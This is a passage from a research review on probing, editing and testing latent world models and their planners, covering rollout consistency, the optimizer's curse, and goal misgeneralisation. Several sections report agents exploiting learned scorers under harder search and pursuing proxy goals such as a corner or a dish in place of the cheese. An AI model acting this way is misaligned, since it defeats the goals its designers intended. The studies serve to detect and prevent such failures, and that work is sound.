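A probe can recover a concept accurately from a model that plans badly. *Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models* (2026) compared versions of LeWorldModel on Push-T, a block-pushing task. Linear probes recovered the physical state from four of them with an R² of 0.89 or 0.90, but those versions' success rates ranged from 49% to 93%. A fifth version, trained without the loss term that prevents collapse, had an R² of −6.14 and succeeded 2% of the time. A very low probe score is therefore a useful warning, even though high scores didn't distinguish the good planners from the mediocre ones.

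One reason is that a model's dynamics can mispredict how a quantity changes, even when a probe can read that quantity. Vakalis (2026), in *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, tested this on three LeWorldModels trained on Cheetah, a simulated runner. A probe recovered the runner's speed with an R² of about 0.6. Vakalis then made matched changes to the actions and ran them in the simulator. The probe could detect their real effects five steps later, though only with an R² of 0.13 to 0.20. The models' own predictions of those effects had an R² between −6.33 and −3.36, far worse than predicting no effect.

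An ordinary comparison of latent states would have missed this. The predicted change in the whole latent state closely resembled the real one, with a cosine similarity of 0.85 to 0.89. But the part of the predicted change that encoded speed was nearly unrelated to the true change in speed, and about twice as large. The failure was less severe in other models. None of five models of another type did clearly worse than predicting no effect, and only one of three LeWorldModels did so on a task with a simulated finger.

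A probe's result also depends on which part of the agent it reads. DreamerV3's encoder produces a set of probabilities and then draws a sample from them. Vakalis could recover the quantity of interest from the probabilities but not from the sample or the model's recurrent memory. The policy receives the sample and the memory, so a probe on the probabilities can detect information that barely reaches the policy.

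An agent's policy, or actor, may not use what its world model has learned about a task. *The World Model Remembers, the Actor Forgets* (2026) trained agents of the DreamerV3 family on sequences of gridworld tasks while keeping all their old experience. The world models retained what the earlier tasks required, but the actors stopped performing those tasks. The actors recovered the old behaviour when they trained on examples generated by the world model.

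### Changing the concept

The simplest way to change the water level inside the latent state is to shift the state along the probe's direction:

z′ = z + αŵ

where ŵ is w scaled to length one. This raises the probe's reading by α‖w‖. If the model uses the level as people would, a higher level in a half-full cup should make the predicted water reach the rim sooner, and the robot should close the tap earlier. Its predictions about the colour of the cup shouldn't change. The designers then repeat the test with shifts of the same length in random directions. If those have the same effect, it has nothing to do with the water level in particular.

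The best direction for reading a concept can be the wrong one for changing it. Suppose the latent state is (ℓ + s, s), where ℓ is the water level and s is the sound of pouring. A linear probe reads the level by subtracting the second number from the first, so its direction is (1, −1). To raise the reading by 1 along this direction, the designers would add (½, −½), which also lowers the sound by ½. If the robot then keeps pouring, they can't tell whether it ignored the level or responded to the quieter sound. Adding (1, 0) would raise the level without changing the sound.

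Zhang shifted the states in the sixth of IRIS's ten transformer layers along the probe directions and used KL divergence to measure how much the predictions of the next symbols changed. For each quantity, the size of the shift correlated strongly with the size of the change (r ≥ 0.96). Zhang concludes that the model functionally uses these representations.

That correlation is much weaker evidence than it seems. KL divergence is zero when there is no shift and can't be negative, so for small shifts in almost any direction it grows roughly as α². For shifts spaced evenly from zero upwards, the correlation between α and α² is √15/4, or about 0.97. A random direction that affected the predictions at all could therefore produce a similar correlation, and Zhang doesn't report testing one. KL divergence also measures how much the predictions changed, not how they changed. If a shift meant to move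 the ball right had moved it left, or scrambled the bricks, the result would look the same. Zhang also didn't test whether the agent's moves changed.

Shifts for the paddle changed the predictions about 16 times as much as shifts for the ball, which Zhang interprets as the model relying more on the paddle. But shifts of the same length could represent a large movement of the paddle and a small movement of the ball. A fairer comparison would move both by the same number of pixels.

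Board games make it easier to define the right change. *MetaOthello* (2026) studies transformers that predict moves, which are not agents. It shifts their internal states to flip or erase a piece, then checks for the altered board. Probes fitted to one version of the rules could edit boards under another version almost as well as that version's own probes, even when the two sets of probes had only moderately similar directions.

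### One edit, twelve predicted steps

A stricter test is to make one edit and check whether the model then predicts the correct altered future without further help. *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (Liu and Chen, 2026) applied this test to a world model of two discs that move and collide in a box. The model received noisy positions and velocities instead of images, summarised them in 192 numbers, and had no planner attached.

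They first confirmed that the model could predict the altered future when it saw the altered disc in the ordinary way. Otherwise, a failed edit would not have shown anything about how the model uses velocity. They then ran 1,024 pairs of histories that differed only in one velocity at one moment, and subtracted the latent states in each pair. This gives the direction in which a real change of velocity moves the latent state, which avoids the problem with the probe's direction. Four directions were enough to summarise the differences for this purpose, but one or two were not. A linear formula, fitted to the same pairs, converted the current state and the requested change of velocity into a shift along those four directions.

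For each new case, Liu and Chen applied the shift once and let the model predict 12 steps with no further observations. They compared these predictions with the simulator's output for the altered velocity. The edited predictions from three newly trained models passed at the following rates.

| Model | No collision | Collision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87% | 91% |
| 2 | 100% | 92% |
| 3 | 71% | 97% |

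The third model's 71% was too low to pass. Random shifts of the same length failed on all three models, and editing the wrong disc or the wrong moment did not reproduce the effect either. The same four directions and formula also worked up to two steps before or after the moment Liu and Chen had fitted them to.

Edits to position show why the controls are necessary. When Liu and Chen moved a disc slightly, the edited predictions passed the basic accuracy test on all three models they tried. But predictions with no edit and predictions after a random shift also passed, perhaps because the moves were too small to change the futures enough for the test to detect. Without those controls, the position edits would have looked successful. The results leave open whether the models represent and use position.

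The velocity result is the clearest evidence here that a world model uses a human concept in its predictions, but the setting was favourable. The model was trained on both ordinary and altered trajectories, velocity was among its inputs, and the formula for the edit used the true physical state. A camera-based model has none of these advantages.

An edit also changes direction as it passes through the model. In a follow-up paper, *Compact but Moving*, Chen and Liu (2026) found that after one step only 1 to 14% of the correction still lay along the original four directions. When they calculated where the model's dynamics would carry those directions, the resulting directions captured 87 to 97% of the correction. Someone who monitored only the original directions would think the edit had vanished while it was still steering the prediction.

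### Concepts spread across many directions

Larger models may not store a concept in just a few directions in their activation space. *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* (Joseph, Garrido and colleagues, 2026) studied V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAE-v2, which are pretrained video encoders, not agents. The study used short videos of a ball rolling at known speeds in eight directions and probed every layer. Probes could read the ball's speed from the earliest layers, but they could reliably read its direction only from about a third of the way through the model. At the same depth, probes began to distinguish possible videos from impossible ones, such as those where an object vanishes, and their accuracy rose from about 50% to between 85 and 95%.

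Joseph and colleagues then stopped those layers from combining information from patches close together in space and time. The R² for direction fell from 0.97 to 0.14, and accuracy on impossible videos fell from 78% to 62%, but accuracy at classifying still images barely changed, from 33.7% to 33.1%. Because the damage was specific to motion, this is stronger evidence than probes alone could give that combining nearby patches in those layers makes direction readable.

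To count how many directions carry the ball's heading, they fitted a probe, removed the part of the code it used, and fitted another to what remained. They could repeat this until they had removed about 40 to 50 separate features. Changing only one of these had little effect on the heading that a probe read. If a later layer averages 40 copies of a quantity, editing one copy moves the average by only a fortieth of the intended amount. A failed edit along a single direction therefore doesn't show that the model ignores the concept.

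Shifting many directions together worked much better. Joseph and colleagues fitted a sequence of probes on 240 videos and used them to turn the encoded heading in 103 other videos to 90°. A separate probe, fitted only on those 103 videos, read the result. The heading it read was on average 82.9° away from 90° before the edit, over 50° away after edits using up to five probes, and 11.9° away with 20. The separate probe is a good safeguard against an edit that changes only the readings of the probes used to design it. But it is still a probe, so the experiment shows that the encoded heading can be rewritten, but not that the model's own predictions change to match.

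### Circuits and features

Researchers can also start from the agent's behaviour and look for the parts of the network that produce it. Sobotka (2025), in *Reverse-Engineering Memory in DreamerV3*, searched for the smallest set of parameters, called a circuit, that still let the agent do tasks requiring memory. As little as 0.16% of the original parameters preserved full performance. Edits guided by these circuits changed the agent's behaviour as intended 90% of the time on average.

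Unlike the tests on IRIS and the video encoders, this one extends to the actions of a complete world-model agent. However, it identifies the parameters that matter for a behaviour, not the concept they compute. The circuit also may not be what the full network normally uses. Sobotka found that keeping only the circuit's parameters could improve an agent that had not finished training. Choosing which parameters to keep can therefore add skill by itself, so the search may partly build a solution instead of finding one already in the network.

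Unlike probes and targeted edits, sparse autoencoders don't require someone to name the concept beforehand. They rewrite each internal state as a combination of a few features from a large learned set, and people then look at the situations that activate each feature. *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (2024) reports features linked to the agents' plans. *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found features for task concepts and for specific moves in an agent that sorts shapes into buckets, but tested only two closely related rules.

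An autoencoder's features aren't always better than the network's own channels. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) applied an autoencoder to a box-pushing agent that has no explicit world model. Every interpretable feature it found was already present in a single channel of the network. For the agent's planned moves, the features scored 5.9% lower than those channels on a measure of accuracy that accounts for both false alarms and misses. Checking the individual channels first takes little effort and would have been enough here.

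### What a passed test leaves open

A probe may be picking up a quantity that is only correlated with the concept. If the water level has a correlation of ρ with the time the tap has been running, a linear probe on a code that contains only the time gets an R² of ρ². With ρ = 0.95, the probe scores 0.90 even though the code has no information about the level itself. A useful extra control is to predict the concept from the quantities known to correlate with it and require the probe to do better. In Breakout, a good player keeps the paddle under the ball, so some of the probe's score for the ball's horizontal position could come from the paddle's position, and Zhang's controls don't measure how much.

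The result may also hold only for situations like those in the test. In *Causal Retention in Interactive Agents* (2026), a linear probe on a frozen language model's states classified proposed links between actions and effects as real or not. Its accuracy was 95.8% on familiar kinds of cases, 84.7% after the experimenters renamed things, and 58.3% after they changed the delay between action and effect. The study used a language model rather than a world-model agent, but the same check applies to the kitchen robot and an opaque mug.

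If the robot's probe fails on the mug, the designers can fit a new one to labelled recordings of mugs. If the new probe fails too, the code probably doesn't contain the level. If it succeeds, the code does contain the level, but in a different form. The robot's reward model and policy may still fail as the first probe did, because they were also fitted to the old form.

The goal may still refer to something other than the intended concept. Designers can also test this with edits, by applying them to the input of the reward model. The earlier reward estimate relied mostly on the sound of a filling cup, so raising the level in silence would add only 0.1 to it, while raising the sound over an empty cup would add 0.9. Zhang, Liu and Chen, and Joseph and colleagues measured only predictions or probe readings, so none of them tested a goal in this way.

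The test would be informative even if the designers had never thought of the sound. The estimate for a full cup in training is 1, and changing the level in the code accounts for only 0.1 of that. Either the goal depends mostly on something they haven't named, or the edit missed some of the places where the code stores the level.

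## Testing imagined futures and the plans built on them

Even if a planning robot's latent state encodes the current water level correctly, its rollouts can predict the wrong level two seconds later. Because the planner keeps the rollout with the best score, it may keep one whose score is badly wrong.

### Faithful world models

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider call a latent world model faithful if it meets two conditions. Let s be the true state, z its code, a the action and f̂ the learned dynamics. Then

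f̂(zₜ, aₜ) = zₜ₊₁

and two moments have the same code only if they have the same true state. The first condition means that predicting from the current code gives the same result as taking the action for real and encoding what the camera then sees. Both conditions apply only once the encoder has received enough images to work out quantities such as velocity.

If a world model is faithful, its imagined codes are identical to the real ones, however long the rollout. A reward model that estimates fullness correctly from real codes will therefore also do so from imagined ones, though it may still reward the wrong thing.

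To measure the first condition, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider encode the start of a recorded episode, roll the model forward H steps with the recorded actions, and compare the result with the code of what really happened:

LRC(H) = R²(z_H, ẑ_H)

Latent rollout consistency is an R² computed across episodes for each number in the code, then averaged with more weight on the numbers that vary more. It is 100% for a faithful model and 0% for one that does no better than predicting the average code.

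A model can have an LRC of 100% and still be useless, for example if its code has collapsed to describe only each episode's wallpaper and contains nothing about the water. LRC therefore needs to be paired with state decoding, because a probe for the water level would fail on such a code. State decoding isn't enough by itself either, since probes on real codes cannot detect faulty dynamics.

Low consistency isn't always harmful. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider gave a CartPole planner exact dynamics but a slightly noisy encoder. The rollouts amplified the noise and consistency collapsed, but reward could stay high.

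### Three models on three simple tasks

They trained DreamerV3, TD-MPC2 and LeWorldModel on Pendulum (swinging up a pole), CartPole (the same with a moving cart) and Reacher (touching a target with a two-joint arm). Each model learned either from the true positions and velocities or from images. They tested the models on 1,000 episodes of largely random actions per task. The table gives 10-step consistency on CartPole as a percentage. For the last column, the encoder also received the true velocities.

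| Model | True state | Images | Images and velocity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 95.2 | 63.8 | 37.9 |
| TD-MPC2 | 97.4 | 29.6 | 80.8 |
| LeWorldModel | 100.0 | 96.7 | 99.6 |

When TD-MPC2 had to learn from images, it lost most of its consistency but little of its reward. Its controller predicts only three steps ahead and then relies on a value estimate, so bad predictions ten steps ahead need not affect its choices. To test how much the value estimate contributed, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider removed it, along with the reward estimate and the policy, and planned using only the frozen dynamics, with a goal specified in decoded positions. The models trained on true states still scored about 900 out of roughly 1,000. Those trained on images scored only about 400 on CartPole and 550 on Pendulum, even with much longer rollouts. They still did well on Reacher, because planning one step ahead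 is enough to solve it.

A value estimate is specific to the task it was learned for, so designers who reuse the dynamics model for a new goal may discard the value estimate that was compensating for the model's poor predictions.

LeWorldModel had the opposite problem. Its image version was highly consistent over ten steps but earned a reward of 151 on CartPole, compared with 757 from true states. Swinging up the pole takes longer than the 30 steps used to measure consistency, so good short predictions weren't enough to plan the whole movement.

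They also examined the large multitask TD-MPC2 agent, using the version that learned 30 tasks from true states. Across those tasks, the rank correlation between reward and 30-step consistency was −0.11. Thirty tasks are too few to estimate a correlation precisely, but enough to rule out a strong positive one. On several walking tasks, the agent earned nearly the maximum reward even though its consistency was close to zero.

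Part of the trouble with images is the lack of velocity information. Supplying velocity raised TD-MPC2's consistency from 29.6% to 80.8%, even though the model received it only when encoding real observations and had to predict it from then on. DreamerV3 got worse, possibly because the velocity reached its encoded state but not the network that predicts that state. Reward barely improved, with LeWorldModel's rising only from 151 to 178.

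The form in which the information arrives also matters. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider passed CartPole's true state through up to three layers of invertible scrambling before LeWorldModel received it. The scrambling removed no information, but consistency and reward fell with each layer, and the planner solved the task only with zero or one layer. A camera image scrambles the physical state far more than these layers do.

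The authors present these results as counterexamples to the idea that successful control implies an accurate model. They tested three model families in simple worlds without randomness, so the results don't show how common the failure is. Their conclusions held when they repeated the tests on each agent's own behaviour. In the abstract, they also claim that no model solved its task by modelling the dynamics faithfully, which seems too strong for LeWorldModel trained on true states. On CartPole, that model had a consistency of 99.9% after 30 steps, an error in decoded velocity below 1% of the control's, and a reward of 757.

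### How planning selects for error

Prediction errors would matter less if the planner met them at random, but choosing the best-looking plan favours plans whose errors point upwards. Suppose N plans are equally good and the estimate of each has an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation σ. The planner picks the plan with the largest error. The chance that all N errors lie below x is Φ(x/σ)ᴺ, where Φ(u) is the chance that a standard normal variable is below u. From this, the average size of the largest error is

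| Plans compared | Average overestimate of the chosen plan |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.5σ |
| 100 | 2.5σ |
| 10,000 | 3.9σ |

If the kitchen robot's estimate of fullness is typically off by 2% of a cup, it will on average overestimate the result of the best-looking of 100 plans by 5% of a cup, and of the best-looking of 10,000 by nearly 8%, even though no single estimate is biased. *SAFER* (2026), a paper on planning for self-driving cars, calls this the optimizer's curse, after work by Smith and Winkler in 2006, and adds that the training data typically don't cover the chosen plans.

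Disappointment is not the same as harm, though. Let the plans also differ in true value, with a standard deviation of τ, and let m be the multiple of σ in the table. On average, the chosen plan is better than a typical plan by

mτ² / √(τ² + σ²)

and the planner overestimates it by

mσ² / √(τ² + σ²).

With τ = σ, both are 1.8σ for 100 plans and 2.7σ for 10,000. Under these assumptions, searching more plans still finds a better one, though it falls further short of its predicted value.

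Harder search makes things worse only if the errors are less regular, for example if a few plans have very large errors, like the futures with foam at the rim. In *Goodhart in the Planner*, Bakshi and Bose (2026) derive the worst case: a planner that picks the best of N plans can overestimate it, relative to the average plan, by up to σ√(N − 1), where σ is the spread of the errors. For 256 plans this is about 16σ, whereas independent normal errors with the same spread would give about 2.8σ. The typical error of a learned concept is therefore a poor guide to the error on the chosen plan.

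The calculation leaves out that real planners also refine their search around whatever has scored well. This could lead them further into regions where the model is wrong, but not every measurement finds this. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) compared the returns predicted for several planners with the returns they received. With ten-step rollouts, every planner's predicted return was too high, by 2.05 to 2.19 units. At longer horizons, a planner that follows gradients was the most optimistic, but combining it with random sampling produced no clear sign of extra exploitation of the model's errors.

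### A learned goal under harder search

Bakshi and Bose measured the effect of search when the goal is a learned concept. They trained a scoring network on pairs of short clips, labelled by which clip was better. A planner took a competent policy copied from demonstrations, tried 256 noisy variations of its next 20 actions, and executed a weighted average that favoured the variations with high scores. They strengthened the search by giving the highest-scoring variations more weight. In most experiments the planner used the true simulator, so prediction errors could not explain a failure.

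In one task, an arm had to open a drawer. The copied policy opened it every time and earned a reward of 898. Hard search raised the reward to 1,090 when the true reward was the scorer. When the scorer was instead trained on 300 comparisons made by one author, gentle search opened the drawer in all 20 runs, but hard search never opened it and earned 216. In a recorded run, the arm pulled about 10 centimetres short of the handle.

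The scorer had agreed with 97% of the human judgements that Bakshi and Bose held back for testing, more than any other scorer they trained. The problem apparently came from 55 pairs that the labeller could not tell apart. When the experimenters ordered every pair by its true return, including those 55, hard search opened the drawer in 6 of 10 runs. The planner compares slight variations of one plan, so it depends on differences that people find too small to judge. A person can reliably tell a full cup from a half-full one and still be unable to say which of 256 nearly full cups is fullest.

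Testing a scorer on ordinary data can't show whether it scores a planner's candidate plans accurately. A scorer trained on 500 artificial labels for the same task got 88% of held-out comparisons right, but its scores had a correlation of only 0.07 with the true return among the planner's own candidate plans. Bakshi and Bose proved that putting more weight on high scores raises the average true return of the selected plans if and only if scores and true returns are positively correlated among the plans the search currently favours.

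The effect isn't universal. On a window-opening task, harder search helped with every number of labels. With 2,000 artificial labels, it was safe on the drawer task but not on the plate-sliding task. The decline persisted on the two tasks where a learned dynamics model replaced the simulator. When half of the 500 labels went to the planner's own attempts, hard search scored 834 on the drawer task instead of 504. These experiments used small networks and mostly ten or twenty runs each.

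### Finding out why a plan failed

A failed plan doesn't show whether the model, the goal or the search was at fault. *Measuring the Planner in Latent World Model Evaluation* (2026) defines model error as the lowest failure rate any planner could achieve with a given model, scoring rule and computing budget. Search error is the additional failure rate of the planner actually used. Nobody can try every planner, but if a better one fails less often under the same conditions, the difference was search error.

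*Search or Scoring?* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) diagnoses individual failures on tasks with a known solution by scoring that solution with the planner's own rule. If the solution scores higher than every plan the search tried, the search missed it. If some failing plan scores at least as well as the solution, the scoring is wrong.

Search caused 29 of DINO-WM's 34 failures on Push-T, while scoring caused all 67 on Metaworld, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks. In one Metaworld failure, the model predicted an open door, but the door stayed half open. The scoring rule, distance to a goal image, was sound when Jia and colleagues applied it to real outcomes, ranking a random success above a random failure 94% of the time. It did so only 54% of the time when applied to predictions, compared with 50% for guessing. A search four times as large lowered the predicted distance on 108 of 112 Metaworld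 tasks but solved 43 of them instead of 45. On Push-T, where the model was good enough, the same increase raised successes from 62 to 70 out of 96. With a second model, the larger search solved 34 Metaworld tasks instead of 27, a difference that could be chance.

*Modeling What Changes* (Thakkar, Shah and Gote, 2026) tested a planner that had to push one of three blocks to a target, using either the true simulator or one of two learned models to predict the results. The planner always succeeded with the simulator but never with either learned model, while random actions succeeded 15% of the time. One model predicted that blocks would move 5 to 10 centimetres without being touched. The other, which first predicts which blocks will move, predicted no movement in the unfamiliar situations that came up during planning.

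After retraining on more varied data, the second model reached 23%, which was not significantly better than random, and the first stayed at zero. Average error had hidden this weakness. Most blocks stay still, so in scenes with five blocks, predicting that nothing ever moves gives an error of 0.107, close to the second model's 0.104. The models received exact block positions, so a poor image encoder did not cause the failures. The result covers one task and two small networks.

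In other cases, the model predicts well but the planner's objective is flawed. Singh (2026), in *The Objective Is the Bottleneck*, studied a LeWorldModel trained on TwoRoom, where an agent moves between two rooms through a door. The agent reached 94% of goals 25 steps away but only 26% of those 100 steps away. The model's predictions were still informative 75 steps ahead, and a linear probe recovered the agent's position with an R² of 0.99. However, the planner minimised the squared distance between codes. That distance stopped rising once two positions were about 80 units apart and fell slightly beyond 120, so moving away from a distant goal could score as progress. In 26 of the 37 failures, the agent ended farther from the goal than it began.

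Singh kept the model frozen and changed only what the planner minimised.

| Quantity minimised | Distant goals reached |
|---|---|
| Squared distance between codes | 26% |
| Distance between decoded positions | 88% |
| Learned estimate of steps to the goal | 98% |

The learned estimate predicted distance in space less accurately than the decoded positions did, but it reflected the longer time it takes to cross the dividing wall. For the planner, "close to the goal" needed to mean quick to reach rather than nearby in space.

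The repair worked less well on the weights released by LeWorldModel's developers, where decoded positions raised success from 14% to 70% and the learned estimate only to 34%. Singh first fitted the estimate to codes of real images, and its error rose by 74% on that model's imagined codes, compared with 3% on the other model's. A concept learned from real codes may therefore not carry over to an unfaithful model's rollouts. Training the estimate on imagined codes as well removed most of the extra error but did not close the gap in planning. The study covers one simple environment, with one training run per model.

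A planner that looks only a few steps ahead can fail even when its predictions are perfect. In *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models*, Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar (2026) tested a planner that used the real simulator to predict five steps ahead and scored each plan by the true distance to the target. Its success rate fell from 92% to 41% when the target moved from five to twenty steps away. With a learned model in place of the simulator, the rate at twenty steps was about the same, at 40%. Reaching a distant target may require a detour, such as moving the gripper around an object first, and a short rollout ends before the distance to the target starts to shrink. The planner needs longer rollouts, nearer subgoals or, as in TwoRoom, a score that measures progress.

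### Which prediction errors change decisions

An error that affects every plan in the same way may do no harm. If the kitchen robot overestimates the water level by one centimetre in every future, the fullest cup is still the fullest. Min, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning*, separated this shared error from errors in the differences between plans. For K plans from the same start, with real outcomes zⱼ, predicted outcomes pⱼ, and averages z̄ and p̄,

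(1/K) Σ‖pⱼ − zⱼ‖² = ‖p̄ − z̄‖² + (1/K) Σ‖(pⱼ − p̄) − (zⱼ − z̄)‖²

The first term on the right, the shared error, was the larger one in 14 of 16 combinations of model and task. But in six of those 14, correcting only the second term led to better choices than correcting only the first, even though it left more total error. In a separate test on LeWorldModel, however, correcting the shared error helped more on two tasks. A shared error can also change the ranking when squared distance to a goal is used.

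Min and colleagues also scored the same plans twice, once by their predicted outcomes and once by their real ones. For LeWorldModel on Push-T, the rank correlation with physical error rose from 0.19 to 0.63 when they used real outcomes, so much of the correct ranking of the plans was lost in prediction. On a task with a cube, the correlation stayed near zero either way, which suggests that the problem was the distance between codes.

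A check that takes less compute is whether a probe can recover the action from the change it causes in the code. In *ATM*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that how well a probe did this on real transitions tracked planning success better than prediction loss did. Predicted transitions need a separate check. The predictor receives the action as input and can leave a trace of it in its output, so a probe may recover the action easily from predicted transitions but fail on real ones.

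### Do world models make goal misgeneralisation worse?

*Safety, Security, and Cognitive Risks in World Models* (Parmar, 2026) states that agents with world models are "especially prone to goal misgeneralisation". One reason it gives is that a world model may learn to predict features that merely correlate with reward, such as the lighting. Another is that an agent can use accurate simulation to discover shortcuts in imagination before trying them.

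The first reason applies equally to agents without an explicit world model. Parmar's experimental evidence for the problem comes from Langosco and colleagues, whose agents had no such model. Parmar's own experiments measured how a disturbance to one observation spreads through a rollout, and did not test what goal an agent had learned.

The second reason is better, but it concerns how much damage a wrong goal does, not how often training produces one. It resembles the argument in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* that better predictions help an agent pursue a biased reward more competently. Bakshi and Bose provide the closest experimental support, since they found that the same learned goal did more harm when the agent searched harder. But they varied the search and not the world model, and the arm in their experiment pulled at empty air, which is a doubtful example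 of competence. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey, similarly concludes that existing studies support the idea that selecting plans exposes an agent to model errors, but do not isolate the world model as the cause of every later failure.

There are also reasons to expect the opposite. Designers can inspect or replace a separate reward model, which they can't do when goal and behaviour share one network. And some world models, like the two in the block-pushing study, predict too poorly for an agent to pursue any goal competently.

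A literature search found no study that trained agents with and without an explicit world model on the same ambiguous task and compared how often each competently pursued the proxy. Such a study might have no capable agent without a world model to use for comparison, because Richens and colleagues proved that a sufficiently general agent contains a recoverable one. It could still test the effect of planning explicitly with a separate model.

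## Training and testing on cases where goal and proxy differ

The designers of the note-seeking kitchen robot could watch it fill thousands of ordinary cups and notice nothing wrong, but a single paper cup would expose the problem. A paper cup is a distinguishing situation, one in which the intended goal and the proxy require different behaviour. Designers can include such situations in training, so that pursuing the proxy earns less reward, or in tests, so that they discover the proxy before anyone relies on the robot. So far, researchers have mostly tried this on agents without an explicit world model.

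### When distinguishing situations are too rare

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) work out how rare situations that distinguish a proxy goal from the intended goal can be before training may fail to correct the proxy. They treat an environment as a set of levels, such as mazes with different layouts, and scale returns between 0 and 1. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is best for the proxy is also best for the intended goal. It is distinguishing if some policy that is best for the proxy falls short of the best possible return on the intended goal by more than a constant C. Distinguishing levels make up a share α of the levels in training and a larger share β of the levels in use.

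Ordinary training aims for the maximum expected value, which is the highest average return over the training levels. Real training never quite gets there, so the theory accepts any policy π whose average return V is within a tolerance ε of the best:

V(π; training) ≥ max V(π′; training) − ε

By Theorem 1, if α ≤ ε, there is an acceptable policy that, when deployed, is optimal for the proxy but falls short on the intended goal by more than βC.

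Suppose α is 0.01 and ε is 0.02. A robot that ignores fullness and pursues the note loses nothing on 99% of the training cups and at most 1 on each of the others, so its average return is at most 0.01 below the best. This is within the tolerance ε, so training may stop there. If 90% of the cups in use are distinguishing and the robot loses more than 0.8 on each, its average return in use is more than 0.72 below the best. The theorem shows that training can end this way, but not how often it does.

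### Training against the worst levels

The remedy in the paper is to change what training minimises. The regret of a policy on a level θ is the gap between the best possible return and the policy's own:

G(π; θ) = max V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ)

Under minimax expected regret, an adversary (the part of the training algorithm that selects levels) picks the mix of levels on which the current policy has the highest average regret, and the policy is trained to minimize this regret. By Theorem 2, any policy whose worst-case average regret is within ε of the minimum gets within ε of the best possible return in use, whatever mix of levels it meets.

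The guarantee holds because the policy can see which level it is in, so a single policy could be optimal on all of them, and the smallest possible worst-case regret is zero. An acceptable policy therefore has a regret of at most ε on the worst mix of levels, and so on every other mix. In the kitchen example, the adversary would supply only paper cups, and the note-seeking robot would have a regret above 0.8, compared with a tolerance of 0.02. If the robot can't see everything that matters about its situation, the guarantee weakens by the regret that even the best policy can't avoid.

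The adversary needs to select mazes for high regret, not just low return, because some mazes have walls that cut off the cheese completely. Every policy gets zero return in those mazes, so none has any regret. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues made the adversary minimise return instead, about 80% of the mazes it kept were unsolvable in most runs of one experiment, and the agents did not learn to handle even ordinary mazes.

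The designers don't need to know what the proxy is, but the adversary must be able to select distinguishing levels, and the reward in those levels must be correct. The paper suggests that a simulator or a learned world model could supply the levels. A learned model makes both requirements harder to meet. A model trained only on cups that ring may predict that a paper cup rings too. And if the returns come from a learned reward model that tracks the note, the note-seeking robot has zero regret, so maximizing regret wouldn't lead the adversary to select paper cups. The correct reward would have to come from outside the agent.

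### Three maze experiments

To test the theory, Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained agents without a world model on mazes of 13 by 13 squares. They varied α from 0.001% to 10% and then tested the agents on distinguishing mazes. The last column shows the approximate share of distinguishing mazes the agents needed in ordinary training to generalise correctly.

| Environment | Intended goal | Proxy goal | Share needed |
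|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top left corner | 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | 1% |
| Keys and chests | Open chests | Collect keys | 10% |

With smaller shares, the agents performed well in ordinary mazes but competently pursued the proxy in mazes where it differed from the goal. Longer training helped only a little. In the dish environment, 1.5 billion steps of ordinary training achieved less than most regret-based methods did in 200 million.

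One regret-based method keeps a store of 4,096 mazes. It repeatedly samples new mazes, estimates the agent's regret on each, keeps those with the highest estimates and trains the agent on them. A more advanced method, ACCEL, also makes small random edits to the stored mazes, so one useful maze can produce many similar ones. In the cheese environments, both methods took about twice as long to run as ordinary training. When the cheese was usually in the corner, all the regret-based agents generalised correctly if 1% of the sampled mazes were distinguishing ones, and some needed fewer. Tests with the cheese in each possible square still found positions where a mostly successful agent failed.

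These methods depend on good estimates of regret, which require knowing the best possible return. ACCEL succeeded in all three environments, even when only one maze in 100,000 distinguished the goal from the proxy, when a separate algorithm solved each maze to find that return. Designers usually have no such algorithm, but they can use the best return the agent has ever achieved on that maze instead. This estimate was misleading in the keys and chests environment. The distinguishing mazes there had ten keys and only three chests, so the agent seldom did well by luck. Its best return stayed low, which made its regret look small, and the adversary passed over the mazes the agent most needed. ACCEL then did worse than ordinary training.

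The dish environment also supports the idea that agents prefer proxies that are easy to detect. The agent's input marked the position of the dish in six layers and the cheese in only one. When the experimenters reduced the dish to one layer, even ordinary training was fairly robust with few mazes that distinguished the cheese from the dish. Adding layers made ordinary training much more likely to fail but had little effect on the regret-based methods.

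### How much variety is enough?

Two earlier studies of CoinRun suggest that slightly varying the coin's position during training can greatly improve how the agent's goal generalises. Langosco and colleagues found that the goal generalised far better when 2% of the training levels had a randomly placed coin, and that more random placement helped further. Shah and colleagues spread the coin evenly over the rightmost 20% of the level during training. In 1,000 test episodes, their agent collected coins anywhere in the level.

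Langosco and colleagues let the coin appear anywhere in 2% of levels and left it at the end in the rest. Shah and colleagues varied its position in every level but never moved it more than 20% of the level's length from the end. They placed it in steps of 10%, so it was probably short of the end in about two thirds of the levels. Shah and colleagues' result therefore shows that an agent can generalise from small displacements to large ones, but not that it can learn from rare ones.

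Langosco and colleagues' maze agent kept relying on location until the cheese's position in training varied over quite a large region. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues confined the cheese in their distinguishing mazes to a square around the corner, ordinary training did badly whatever the size of the square. The studies used different environments, networks and training lengths, so designers can't assume that 2% or 10% will be enough for a new task. According to Theorem 1, the share of distinguishing cases needed depends on how far training stops from the optimum, which designers seldom know.

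### Keeping rival readings of the reward

If designers can collect new situations but cannot supply rewards for them, they can look for several interpretations of the reward that all fit the training data and find where those interpretations disagree. This is one way to do concept extrapolation, which means safely extending a learned concept to new environments. Armstrong and colleagues tested a concept extrapolation algorithm called ACE on CoinRun.

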